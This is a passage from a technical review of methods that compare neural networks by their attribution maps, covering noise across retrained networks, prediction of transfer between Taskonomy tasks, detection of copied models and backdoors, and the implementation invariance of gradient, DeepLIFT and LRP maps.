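In the same study, adversarial training also raised the similarity between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The two tasks are somewhat related, but the result suggests that robust training may raise the floor (the similarity between networks trained for unrelated tasks) as well as the ceiling (the similarity between networks trained for the same task). A high map similarity between two robust networks therefore needs to be compared with a floor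 measured on robust networks.

### Different evidence or noisy maps?

When the maps of retrained networks agree poorly, the networks may rely on different parts of the input, in which case the maps are correct and the low score reflects a real difference. Alternatively, the networks may rely on the same parts, and the maps may be too noisy to show it.

For some methods, one can measure the noise by running the method twice on the same network. *SAM* (2020) did this with Meaningful Perturbation, which starts from a random mask and searches for the smallest mask that changes the network's decision. Changing the random seed changed the map even though the network, and therefore the evidence it relied on, stayed the same. The maps changed less for robust networks.

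Gradients have no such randomness, since computing one twice gives the same numbers. But the gradient at one image may be unlike the gradients at almost identical images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image to deal with this. Woerl found that SmoothGrad maps still varied between retrained networks, so at least some of the disagreement has a cause other than this sensitivity to small changes in the image.

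A stable mean map over seeds does not establish that the differences between individual maps are noise. Woerl showed that the mean map stabilises after averaging a fairly small number of networks, as one would expect if each map were a common pattern plus noise. But real differences between networks average out too. If half of all retrained networks recognised cats by their ears and half by their tails, and every map were perfectly accurate, the mean map of 50 networks would still be stable and would show both ears and tails.

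The better test doesn't use maps. Nanda and colleagues trained two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations, then applied image inversion to the first network, starting from random noise instead of another photograph. The first network responded almost identically to the inverted image and the target photograph. If the second network relied on the same features, it should also respond almost identically to both.

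When one network treated a pair of images alike, the other often didn't. The score for this, which would be 1 if the second network also treated every such pair alike, was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. The two networks predicted the same class for only 52% of the images made with one network and 35% of those made with the other. On ordinary photographs, the same two networks had a CKA score of 0.97, which is nearly identical. With adversarial training, the scores for the image pairs rose to about 0.93, and the networks predicted the same class for about 90% of the images.

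So networks that differ only in their random start can rely on different features, and adversarial training reduces the difference. This supports the first explanation, but images that started as noise are unlike any photograph, and two networks that respond differently to them might still use the same features on real photographs. The amount of disagreement also depends a great deal on the images tested. When Nanda and colleagues used images chosen specifically to make two networks respond differently, the score fell below 0.1 even after adversarial training.

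Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and these experiments do not show how much each contributes to a cosine of 0.2. One could test a particular pair by blanking out the regions that are prominent in only one network's map. If the maps are right, that network's output should change much more than the other's. If both outputs change equally, the difference between the maps was noise.

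### Averaging over retrained networks

Whatever the cause of the variation, averaging the maps of several retrained networks reduces it. If each side of a comparison is an average over $n$ networks, the variance falls by a factor of $n$ and the expected cosine becomes

$$\cos \approx \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{\text{SNR}^2 + 1/n}.$$

With the ratio of 0.59 that Woerl measured for ResNet18, the ceiling rises quickly:

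| Networks averaged on each side | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.95 |

Ten networks on each side would be enough for many comparisons, but that means training 20 networks to get one score.

One can also average the networks' outputs and compute the map of the combined model. As with averaging over hidden units, this gives the same result as averaging the separate maps for plain gradients, but not for saliency. In 2022, Emily Black and colleagues proposed a version of this called selective ensembles, which train several models from random starting conditions and give no prediction when the models disagree too much. They found that the predictions and attributions became more consistent.

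Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 heads across the six architectures. The averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture. But computing a masking map for the combined model took several hours per image. LIME was faster, but its maps correlated with the masking maps at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

Averaging maps across networks suits questions about a type of network or a training set, such as whether networks trained on two hospitals' scans tend to use the same signs of disease. It does not help an auditor who has to approve one particular network, because the average describes what such networks typically rely on and may hide a shortcut that only this one learned. It is also unsuitable for detecting copied models, because it removes the differences that distinguish a copy from an independently trained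 network.

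## How well the scores predict transfer and detect copies

Two networks trained for the same task can have a cosine as low as 0.2, but low scores can still rank networks correctly. A developer choosing among twenty networks only needs the related ones to score higher than the unrelated ones, and the owner of a stolen model only needs copies to score higher than independently trained networks. Researchers have tested the first use against measured transfer between tasks and the second on copies made for the test.

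### Measuring transfer directly

The transfer tests take their correct answers from *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018). The team collected 4 million photographs of indoor scenes, each labeled for 26 vision tasks, and trained one network per task on the same images. Each network has an encoder, which compresses the photograph into a representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into the task's output. All the encoders use the same modified ResNet-50 design.

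To measure how much a source task helps with a target task, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took the encoder trained for the source task and froze its weights.
2. They trained a small network, the readout, to produce the target task's output from the encoder's representation. It had up to 16,000 training images, compared with 120,000 for the original networks.
3. They measured the errors on new images.

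The readout is deliberately small so that it succeeds only if the representation contains the necessary information in an easily usable form. A large readout with plenty of data could succeed with almost any representation, even the raw photograph, so its success would provide little information about the source task.

Errors in depth and errors in scene classification have different units, so Zamir and colleagues converted them into win rates. For each target, they took every pair of sources and counted the test images on which each source did better. Suppose source A beats B on 80% of images, B beats C on 67%, and A beats C on 89%. The ratios of wins to losses are 4, 2 and 8. Scores in the proportion 8:2:1 fit all three ratios, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. Real ratios are rarely this consistent, so the team took the scores from the principal eigenvector of the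 matrix of ratios, which gives a compromise among them.

The project trained about 3,000 transfers, some from several sources at once, and took 47,886 GPU hours. The resulting table is directional. For example, an encoder trained to find surface normals (the direction each surface faces) was a better source for depth than a depth encoder was for normals, although one can calculate normals from depth.

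The rankings held up fairly well on other data. When Zamir and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on two outside datasets, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.857 for scenes and 0.823 for objects. They caution that the results are in principle specific to their models and data. The table also doesn't show which tasks to train together in one network. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) reports notable differences between how well tasks train together and how well they transfer.

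### Two rivals that compare hidden layers

Attribution maps have to compete with methods that compare the networks' activations and need no backward pass. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) represents each hidden unit by the list of its activations on the probe images. It then works in three steps:

1. In each layer, it keeps the combinations of units that account for most of the variation.
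2. It finds the combination in one layer and the combination in the other that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on.
3. It averages the correlations.

Suppose one network has a unit for brightness and a unit for redness, while another has units for their sum and their difference. No unit in the first network matches a unit in the second, but SVCCA gives a similarity of 1 because combinations of units match perfectly.

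RSA compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of probe images produce similar activations in each. The usual version measures the difference between two images as one minus the correlation of their activations, then takes the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of differences. The score rises if both networks produce similar activations for two kitchens and very different activations for a kitchen and a bathroom. The layers being compared can have different numbers of units.

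In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Dwivedi and Roig applied RSA to the Taskonomy encoders, using 500 images (124,750 pairs). Over 17 target tasks, the scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.76 with measured transfer. The top-ranked source transferred best for 7 tasks and was among the best five for 16. The choice of layer mattered a great deal because the networks looked alike early in the encoder, whatever their task, and clear groups of 2D, 3D and semantic tasks appeared only at the end.

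All these comparisons, including those of attribution maps, require a network already trained for the target task, which is a problem for a developer who wants to avoid training one from scratch. Dwivedi and Roig addressed this for RSA by training small networks on photographs of a single building. The resulting similarity rankings had a mean correlation of about 0.85 with those from the full networks.

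### Choosing sources by their maps

In 2019, Song and colleagues computed attribution maps for the outputs of 20 Taskonomy encoders. For each target task, they counted a source as correct if it was among the five with the best measured transfer. With ε-LRP and about 1,000 COCO photographs, about 85% of the three highest-ranked sources were correct. Choosing at random from 19 sources would give 26%. The computation took about 20 GPU hours.

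Gradient × input and ε-LRP generally did better than saliency. Song and colleagues suggest this is because gradients alone do not fully reflect how relevant an input is to the output. Another possible reason is that even saliency's lowest scores are high, which leaves less room to tell networks apart.

Top-3 precision is a lenient test because it counts the fifth-best source as much as the best. In *Duality Diagram Similarity*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020) criticised such measures for ignoring the order within the top group and everything below it, and compared complete rankings for 17 tasks instead. Rank correlations with measured transfer were 0.682 for ε-LRP and 0.605 for saliency, against 0.777 for RSA. The maps also took 3,200 to 5,600 seconds, compared with 78 for RSA.

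Dwivedi and colleagues' own measure reached 0.862. It resembles RSA but first standardises each hidden unit, so that units with large activations do not dominate. They were promoting this method and chose it from 36 variants using the same Taskonomy results, so its score is probably a little inflated. But all six variants with this standardisation scored at least 0.841, so the lead over the maps doesn't depend on having picked the best one.

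### Why two correlations disagree

Song and colleagues also compared the maps with SVCCA. Across the Taskonomy encoders, the two methods' similarities had a Pearson correlation of 0.939 but a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.660.

The diagonal of the tables could explain much of the gap. A 20 × 20 table has 20 entries that compare a network with itself, and both methods give these the highest possible similarity. The paper does not say whether the calculation left them out. Suppose it included them, and the other 380 entries average 0.3 in both tables, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if those 380 entries were unrelated between the two tables, the Pearson correlation would be 0.91, while the Spearman correlation would be 0.14. A few pairs of nearly identical tasks could have a similar effect, because Pearson correlations are sensitive to extreme values.

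The lower figure is the relevant one for choosing a source, because the choice depends only on how the candidates rank. If the diagonal was included, the rank correlation for pairs of different networks would be even lower, at about 0.60.

In the published reviews of Song and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked why the maps were compared with SVCCA at all, since measured transfer was available and is what matters in practice. Another asked what advantage the maps had over SVCCA. The paper reports that maps made with gradient × input and ε-LRP predicted transfer as well as SVCCA or better, and that maps are several times faster to compare. The speed argument is weaker because RSA was even faster than the maps in the 2020 comparison.

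### Networks with different architectures

The 2019 paper also compares 18 networks from outside Taskonomy. Ten classify ImageNet photographs and four fill in missing parts of images (inpainting). The other four estimate depth, label regions, align faces and detect faces. Nobody had measured transfer between these networks, so Song and colleagues could compare the maps only with SVCCA, which grouped the networks similarly.

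The ImageNet classifiers clustered together, and within that cluster networks of similar design were grouped together too. ResNet50 was closer to the two larger ResNets than to the VGG, MobileNet or Inception networks, although all of them had the same task and training data. The four inpainting networks also clustered together, despite being trained on pictures as different as faces and landscapes. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that networks for the same task play similar roles in transfer, but the four networks also have the same architecture, which could equally explain the cluster.

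Song and colleagues tested a colourisation network from a separate project and found that its maps were most similar to those of Taskonomy's own colourisation network. This result is harder to attribute to architecture, which makes it the kind of evidence the method needs, but it is a single case.

### A symmetric score and puzzling maps

The reviewers raised three further objections. The first was that transfer is directional while the score is not. Using only rankings, as Song and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a symmetric score can't reproduce every set of rankings. Suppose B is the best source for A, C is the best for B, and A is the best for C. A symmetric score $s$ would then need

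$$s(A,B) > s(A,C), \qquad s(B,C) > s(A,B), \qquad s(A,C) > s(B,C),$$

which is impossible, because together these say that $s(A,B)$ is greater than itself. The reviewer asked for a measurement of how much the restriction costs, which the paper doesn't give. *Task2Box* (2024) takes a different approach and represents each task as a box. A small box can lie entirely inside a large one that is mostly outside the small one, so the relationship can differ by direction.

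The second objection was that the reviewer saw no clear connection between the highlighted areas and the tasks. For example, the maps for 3D tasks did not seem to highlight the parts of the scene that matter for 3D. The reviewer accepted that the scores predicted transfer. However, this is weak evidence of shared reliance, because the scores may rank the sources well while reflecting some other trace of the training task, such as fine-grained patterns in the gradients.

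The encoders were trained on Taskonomy's indoor scenes, but probe images from COCO or a different collection of indoor scenes gave better predictions of transfer than Taskonomy's own images. Song and colleagues conjecture that more complex textures separate the attributions better.

Dwivedi and colleagues found the opposite for their measure, which uses activations. Its correlation with transfer on Taskonomy was 0.86 with Taskonomy's images and about 0.82 with images from two other collections. The drop was much larger for Pascal VOC segmentation, a new task with its own photographs, where the correlation fell from 0.77 with Pascal VOC images to 0.58 and 0.52 with images from elsewhere. So maps and activations may need different probe images, and images from another collection that work for one may not work for the other.

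### Maps against relations between inputs

Song and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *DEPARA*, which adds a form of RSA, based on the relations between inputs, to the mean cosine of the maps. They reason that a good source must contain the information the target needs, which the maps should indicate, and in an accessible form, which the relations between inputs should indicate.

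The table gives the share of each method's top five sources that were among the true top five, averaged over 17 tasks.

| Probe images | Maps alone | Input relations alone | Both | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| COCO | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Maps alone did worse than input relations on two of the three probe sets and better on COCO. Each figure is based on 85 choices (five for each of 17 tasks), so the difference between 0.68 and 0.75 is six choices and the difference between 0.78 and 0.65 is eleven. The maps did better as the probe images became less like the training images, as they had in 2019, while the input relations did worst on COCO.

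Combining the two worked at least as well as using either alone, and seems to make the method less sensitive to the probe set. On Taskonomy's images, however, adding the maps did not improve the top five. The team chose how to weight the two using a small subset of the same networks, which gives the combined score a slight advantage.

### Choosing a layer

A developer who has chosen a source network still has to decide how many of its layers to keep. *DEPARA* tested this with its ImageNet and synthetic-picture networks, both VGG-19s. The team kept each network's layers up to a cut-off, retrained the rest on the photographs of twelve kinds of object, and repeated this for each possible cut-off.

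For the ImageNet network, the maps predicted the best layer poorly. The mean cosine, which stayed between 0.45 and 0.55, was highest at layers 9 to 12. With a tenth of the target training images, accuracy at those layers was 73% to 77%, while layers 15 to 17 reached about 81%. With a hundredth of the images, layers 9 to 12 reached 53% to 63%, compared with 74% at layer 17.

For the synthetic-picture network, map similarity fell with depth. Accuracy peaked at layer 5 with a tenth of the images and at layer 13 with a hundredth of them. The maps can't reflect this shift because they don't depend on how much training data the new task has.

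The paper lists results for 14 layers. Ranking those layers by each score gives these correlations with their accuracy:

| Starting network | Share of target images | Maps alone | Input relations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1/10 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 1/100 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic pictures | 1/10 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic pictures | 1/100 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

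The combined scores average 0.92, close to the 0.913 that the team reports. In three of the four cases, the input relations predicted much better than the maps. With a tenth of the images, adding the maps still raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.87 in one case and from 0.48 to 0.95 in another. With a hundredth of the images, the heavier weight on the input relations left the maps with almost no influence.

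### Following the gradient along a path

A gradient describes a network only near one photograph. *ModelGiF* compares gradients accumulated along a line from an all-zero image to the photograph $x$:

$$g(t) = \int_0^t \nabla M(\alpha x)\, d\alpha, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $M$ is the length of the encoder's output. The distance between networks A and B for that photograph is

$$\int_0^1 \Big(1 - \cos\big(g_A(t),\, g_B(t)\big)\Big)\, dt,$$

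and the total distance adds this up over all the photographs. At $t = 1$, multiplying $g$ by the input gives integrated gradients, so the method compares everything on the way there as well as the final result.

A small example shows why this can help. Take two networks that compute

$$A = \min(x_1,\, x_2 + 0.5), \qquad B = \max(x_1 - 0.5,\, x_2).$$

On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the gradient of A is $(1, 0)$ for the first half and $(0, 1)$ for the second. B has the same gradients in the reverse order. By the end, both have accumulated $(0.5, 0.5)$, so their integrated gradients are identical. But halfway along, A has accumulated $(0.5, 0)$ and B has accumulated $(0, 0.5)$, and the cosine between the two is 0. The distance over the whole line is 0.65.

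The table lists the resulting rank correlations with Taskonomy's measured transfer beside those from 2020. The row labelled "DeepLIFT" probably shows results for gradient × input. Zest, discussed below, compares simple models fitted to each network's outputs.

| Measure | Dwivedi and colleagues | *ModelGiF* |
|---|---|---|
| Zest | – | 0.359 |
| Saliency | 0.605 | 0.619 |
| "DeepLIFT" | 0.681 | 0.685 |
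| ε-LRP | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| RSA | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| *ModelGiF* | – | 0.830–0.835 |
| Duality diagram similarity | 0.862 | – |

*ModelGiF* clearly improved on the earlier map-based scores and on RSA. It did about as well with ordinary photographs as with mixtures of photographs or images altered to mislead a network. With only 16 images, it roughly matched RSA. But the paper reports an improvement from 0.777 to 0.835 and omits the 0.862 published three years earlier, apparently under the same protocol. That earlier result came from a method that needs only forward passes, and it remained the highest published score in the table.

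### Local linear fits

Zest, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses LIME's linear fits instead of gradients. According to the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), Zest selects some training images and fits one linear model to the altered versions of each image. The weights of all these models form the network's signature, and the distance between two networks is the distance between their signatures.

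By default, Zest queries each network 128,000 times, using 1,000 altered versions of each of 128 images. It needs only the network's outputs, so the owner of a model can apply it to a competitor's product without seeing the weights. Gradient-based attribution methods normally need access to the network itself.

Zest's poor result on Taskonomy may come from the choice of target output. Its linear models have separate weights for each output. If the outputs are hidden units, which have no counterparts in another encoder, comparing their weights is meaningless. The weights for class scores can be compared when both networks have the same classes, as a stolen classifier and the original usually do.

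### Recognising copies

To detect a copy with Zest, the owner sets a distance threshold and treats any network closer than that as pirated. According to the survey, fingerprinting methods are sensitive to this choice. A threshold that is too loose leads to false accusations.

*ModelGiF* reports the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy looks closer to the original than a randomly chosen unrelated network does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team made some copies by fine-tuning the original, removing some of its weights (pruning) or transferring it to new classes. They made others by extraction, in which a thief trains a new network on the original's outputs.

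*ModelGiF* had an AUC of 1.00 for every kind of copy, on both CIFAR and a small version of ImageNet. Most of these cases were easy, since SAC, an earlier method that compares how a network relates different inputs to one another, also scored 1.00 on all but one. The exception was extraction followed by adversarial training, where SAC scored 0.92 and 0.91 and two other methods scored between 0.52 and 0.78. *ModelGiF*'s perfect score there is its most impressive result, because adversarial training changes a network's maps considerably.

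According to the paper, the benchmark is too small and too easy for a thorough comparison. An AUC of 1.00 also doesn't provide a threshold that will work for a new model. Still, copy detection is a more promising use of map similarity than the low ceilings for retrained networks might suggest. The variation between retrained networks' maps makes shared reliance hard to recognise, but it also helps distinguish a fine-tuned copy, which inherits the original's weights.

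### Checking deleted data and outsourced training

*ModelGiF* also tests whether a network has "unlearned" 128 training images that someone asked to have removed. It compares an original classifier's gradients on those images with the gradients of three other classifiers. The first was trained on all the data from a different random start, the second was trained from scratch without the 128 images, and the third was the original after further optimisation meant to make it forget them.

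The classifier that had never seen the images was farther from the original than the one that had trained on all the data. The score was sensitive here, because the training of both classifiers differed from the original's in nearly the same way. The classifier that was supposed to forget the images was much closer to the original than either, and the paper concludes that such methods do not remove the data thoroughly. This conclusion is weaker, because that classifier started from the original's weights and would be close to the original whether or not it had forgotten the images. A better control would be the original after the same amount of further training without any attempt to forget.

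*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses model distances to detect backdoors, which are hidden responses to some trigger in the input. A company that pays a cloud provider to train its network risks the provider inserting one. The method divides training into short runs and sends some of these to several providers, all starting from the same weights. It then compares the returned networks using distances such as Zest. Honest providers should return similar networks, which are the right control for this comparison. The network from a provider that also trained a backdoor should differ from them.

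When half of the providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor, the method correctly identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that the providers do not collude and that some are honest. The honest providers show how much variation to expect, so Jia and colleagues do not need to interpret a raw distance between two networks. The method would not help decide whether two networks with different histories do related work.

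### One architecture and about twenty tasks

The Taskonomy encoders are unusually easy to compare because they share an architecture, training settings and training images, so nearly all the differences between them come from the task. In a public collection of networks, architecture also varies and can distort the ranking. Suppose a related VGG network has a cosine of 0.50 with the target, and an unrelated ResNet would have 0.35 if architecture had no effect. If the target is also a ResNet and the shared architecture adds 0.20, the unrelated network scores 0.55 and ranks above the related one.

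Architecture also affects Zest's distances, although Zest uses only the networks' outputs. *Bad Citrus* (2022) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the nearest network by Zest's cosine distance had the same type of architecture in 9 of 10 cases. All of these networks had the same task, so the result does not show that architecture would outweigh a difference in task.

Another problem is that there are only 17 tasks, and they fall into a few obvious families. Eight concern the 3D shape of the scene, such as depth, curvature and surface normals. If the five best sources for a 3D task were all among the other seven 3D tasks, a method that picked at random from those seven would be right 5/7 of the time, or 71%. The maps in *DEPARA* scored 68% to 78% across all tasks. Song and colleagues compared their results with random choice from all the tasks, which is much easier to beat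 than random choice within the right family.

A developer may only need to recognise the family. When Dwivedi and Roig fine-tuned Taskonomy networks for Pascal VOC segmentation, they measured the average overlap between predicted and correct regions. Four good sources, including networks for classifying objects and scenes, scored between 0.649 and 0.653, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Two bad sources, an autoencoder and a vanishing-point network, scored about 0.59, below the 0.608 from random starting weights.

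Recognising the family is weak evidence of shared reliance, though, because many differences between 2D and 3D networks could reveal it. The comparisons use only one trained network per task. The 17 results are not independent, because each network appears in all 17 rankings, as the target in one and a source in the rest. Dwivedi and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.08 for their own correlation when they resampled the probe images, so the gap between 0.835 and 0.862 may mean little.

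A harder test would use several architectures and several retrained networks for each task, and score the rankings only within each task family. If the maps still ranked the best source for surface normals first among 3D-task networks with different architectures, neither shared architecture nor broad task type could explain the success.

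## When networks with the same function get different maps

Low map similarity is evidence that two networks work differently only if networks that work alike get similar maps. The strictest test uses two networks that give the same output for every input, because any difference between their maps must then come from the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation-invariant if it always gives such networks identical maps.

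### Equal functions have equal gradients

Gradients have this property. Let $e_i$ be a step in feature $i$ alone. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{t \to 0}\frac{f(x + t e_i) - f(x)}{t} = \lim_{t \to 0}\frac{g(x + t e_i) - g(x)}{t} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}.$$

A network's gradients with respect to its input depend only on the function it computes, so two networks with the same function have the same gradients. Saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients use no other information about the network, so they give both networks the same maps. LIME and SHAP use only the network's outputs, so their maps are also the same, apart from differences due to random sampling.

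DeepLIFT also uses the activations of hidden units, which is why it fails on the network that Sundararajan and colleagues pair with $f$:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The network $g$ differs only in subtracting the 1 before the first ReLU instead of after it. This changes the last sum only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then the sum is zero or negative in both networks, so both return 0.

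At $(3, 1)$, with an all-zero baseline, DeepLIFT treats $g$ as follows:

1. The sum entering $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3.
2. $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ goes from 0 to 1, as its input does, so its multiplier is 1.
3. The last sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the last multiplier is also 1.
4. The scores are $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$.

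The map of $g$ is therefore $(2, -1)$, while that of $f$ was $(1.5, -0.5)$. The scores in each map sum to 1, the change in the output, but the split differs because a different ReLU switches on in each network. In $f$ it is the last ReLU, whose factor of 1/2 shrinks both scores. In $g$ it is the first, whose factor of 2/3 shrinks only the score of $x_1$.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule doesn't hold for ratios of differences. The rule fails only when several paths meet, as they do in the last sum here. Along a single path it holds, because the intermediate differences cancel.

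### Whether LRP fails depends on the bias

Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP as failing on the same pair. This is wrong for ε-LRP with the bias in the denominator and $\varepsilon$ near zero, because in ReLU networks that version equals gradient × input and so must give $f$ and $g$ the same map.

ε-LRP does fail if its denominator leaves out the bias, as in the rule that You and colleagues use. In $g$, the last unit has no bias, so it passes 2 to the first hidden unit and −1 to the second. Each hidden unit has a single input, which receives all of that unit's relevance. The result is $(2, -1)$, the same as DeepLIFT's.

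| Method | Map of $f$ | Map of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| ε-LRP, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| ε-LRP, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Leaving out the bias makes the scores sum to the output but breaks invariance. A large $\varepsilon$ also breaks invariance, even with the bias included. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the maps are $(1.125, -0.25)$ for $f$ and $(1, -0.25)$ for $g$.

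### How much the violation matters

The two DeepLIFT maps have a cosine of 0.99, so comparing them would not lead a reader to conclude that $f$ and $g$ do different work. With an all-zero baseline, and wherever the output and $x_2$ are positive, the map of $f$ is proportional to $(x_1, -x_2)$ and the map of $g$ is $(x_1 - 1, -x_2)$. Their cosine is always above 0.71, so the maps differ only moderately even in the worst case.

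Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training from different random starts can produce the same function with different weights. In a ReLU network, the two most familiar ways for this to happen don't change DeepLIFT's attributions to the inputs. One is renumbering the hidden units. The other is doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. The unit's multiplier stays the same, and the two changes to the weights cancel.

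Woerl's measurements imply a cosine of only about 0.2 between the gradient maps of retrained networks. A failure of invariance can't explain this either, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradients. The retrained networks must compute different functions, at least close to the photographs.

The violation can be much larger when a network multiplies activations, as transformers do. You et al. take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24, and apply AttnLRP's rule of splitting relevance equally between two factors. The map is $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.83, and the top-ranked feature changes from $x_3$ to $x_1$. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

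Two networks that compute the same function can get maps whose cosine similarity is arbitrarily close to zero. If a network multiplies ten factors from left to right, the last factor gets half the relevance, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Multiplying from right to left reverses the order, and the cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.02.

This choice arises in real networks. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, a programmer can compute $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ and get the same output. You and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on handwritten digits and found that the two orders gave LRP maps that were not fully correlated. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way.

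Invariance also applies only to the networks' shared output. Song and colleagues computed maps for hidden layers, which can differ even when two networks compute the same function, as $f$ and $g$ do. At $(0.9, 0.1)$, the first hidden layer has activations $(0.9, 0.1)$ in $f$ and $(0, 0.1)$ in $g$. With the norm of the layer as the target, as in *DEPARA*, the gradient × input maps have a cosine of 0.01. Networks with the same function can therefore look unrelated even under an invariant method.

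### Normalisation layers

The most common practical case involves batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each activation using averages collected during training. Once training is over, it is a fixed operation: subtract $\mu$, divide by $s$, multiply by $\gamma$ and add $\beta$. If it follows a weighted sum with weights $w$ and bias $b$, one layer can do the work of both:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\gamma}{s}(b - \mu) + \beta.$$

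Merging a normalisation layer into the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged but can change maps made by propagation rules. Suppose the normalisation layer subtracts 2 from the first input and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer adds the results. At $(3, 1)$ the output is 2. If the bias is left out of the denominator, ε-LRP gives $(1, 1)$ when the layers are separate and $(1.5, 0.5)$ when they are merged. If the bias is included, it gives $(3, 1)$ whether or not they are merged.

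Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, recommend merging these layers before computing any map. This is simple for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet networks, where normalisation comes straight after a weighted sum. In a DenseNet, a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next weighted sum, so they first swap the ReLU and the normalisation by changing the ReLU's threshold. Merging generally improved the maps in their tests, though the size of the gain depended on the quality measure.

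*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also merges the layers, but notes that other work skipped them in the backward pass. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) merges them and warns that some LRP rules, such as the positive-only $z^+$ rule, distribute relevance differently in equivalent networks. Software that prepares networks for deployment often merges the layers too, so a network and its deployed version may get different maps. Anyone comparing two networks with LRP or DeepLIFT should first merge the layers in both.

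### The same pictures in different numbers

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, study two networks that differ only in how their inputs encode brightness. The first takes handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and classifies them with 98.3% accuracy. The second takes the same digits with every pixel value shifted by $m = -1$, so the values run from −1 to 0.

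They did not train the second network. They copied the first one's weights and changed only the biases of the first layer, from $b_1$ to $b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$. Each first-layer sum then comes out the same:

$$w^\top(x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + w^\top m + b_1 - w^\top m = w^\top x + b_1.$$

All later activations, the predictions and the gradients are therefore identical for every digit. Strictly speaking, the two networks are different functions of the numbers they receive, so giving them different maps does not violate implementation invariance. But a person comparing them would care about how they respond to the picture, and in that sense they are the same function.

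| Method | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| Gradient × input | No |
| LRP | No |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | Yes |

Gradient × input can fail badly here. The first network receives black pixels as 0, so its whole map lies on the white strokes, while the second receives white pixels as 0, so its whole map lies on the background. For a purely black-and-white digit, the two maps don't overlap, so their cosine is exactly 0. Grey pixels make it slightly negative because their values are positive in one encoding and negative in the other.

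Integrated gradients has the same problem if the baseline is "all zeros", which means a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. If the baseline is a black image for both, the difference $x - \bar x$ is the same and so is the map. DeepLIFT should behave the same way, since each hidden unit then has the same activation in both networks on the input, and likewise on the baseline.

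Setting the baseline to the lowest pixel value does not always give both networks the same map. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, and this rule then gave different maps too. The safe procedure is to choose one picture as the baseline and convert it for each network in the same way as the photographs.

If networks come from different projects, gradient × input could therefore group them by their preprocessing. Saliency would not have this problem if the preprocessing differed only by a shift.

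### Adding the same amount to every class score

A classifier usually turns its class scores $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities with the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function $u(x)$ of the input to all the scores without changing the probabilities:

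$$\frac{e^{S_i + u}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + u}} = \frac{e^u\, e^{S_i}}{e^u \sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_i.$$

The gradient of each score does change, from $\nabla S_i$ to $\nabla S_i + \nabla u$. Since $u$ can be anything, the new gradient can be anything too.
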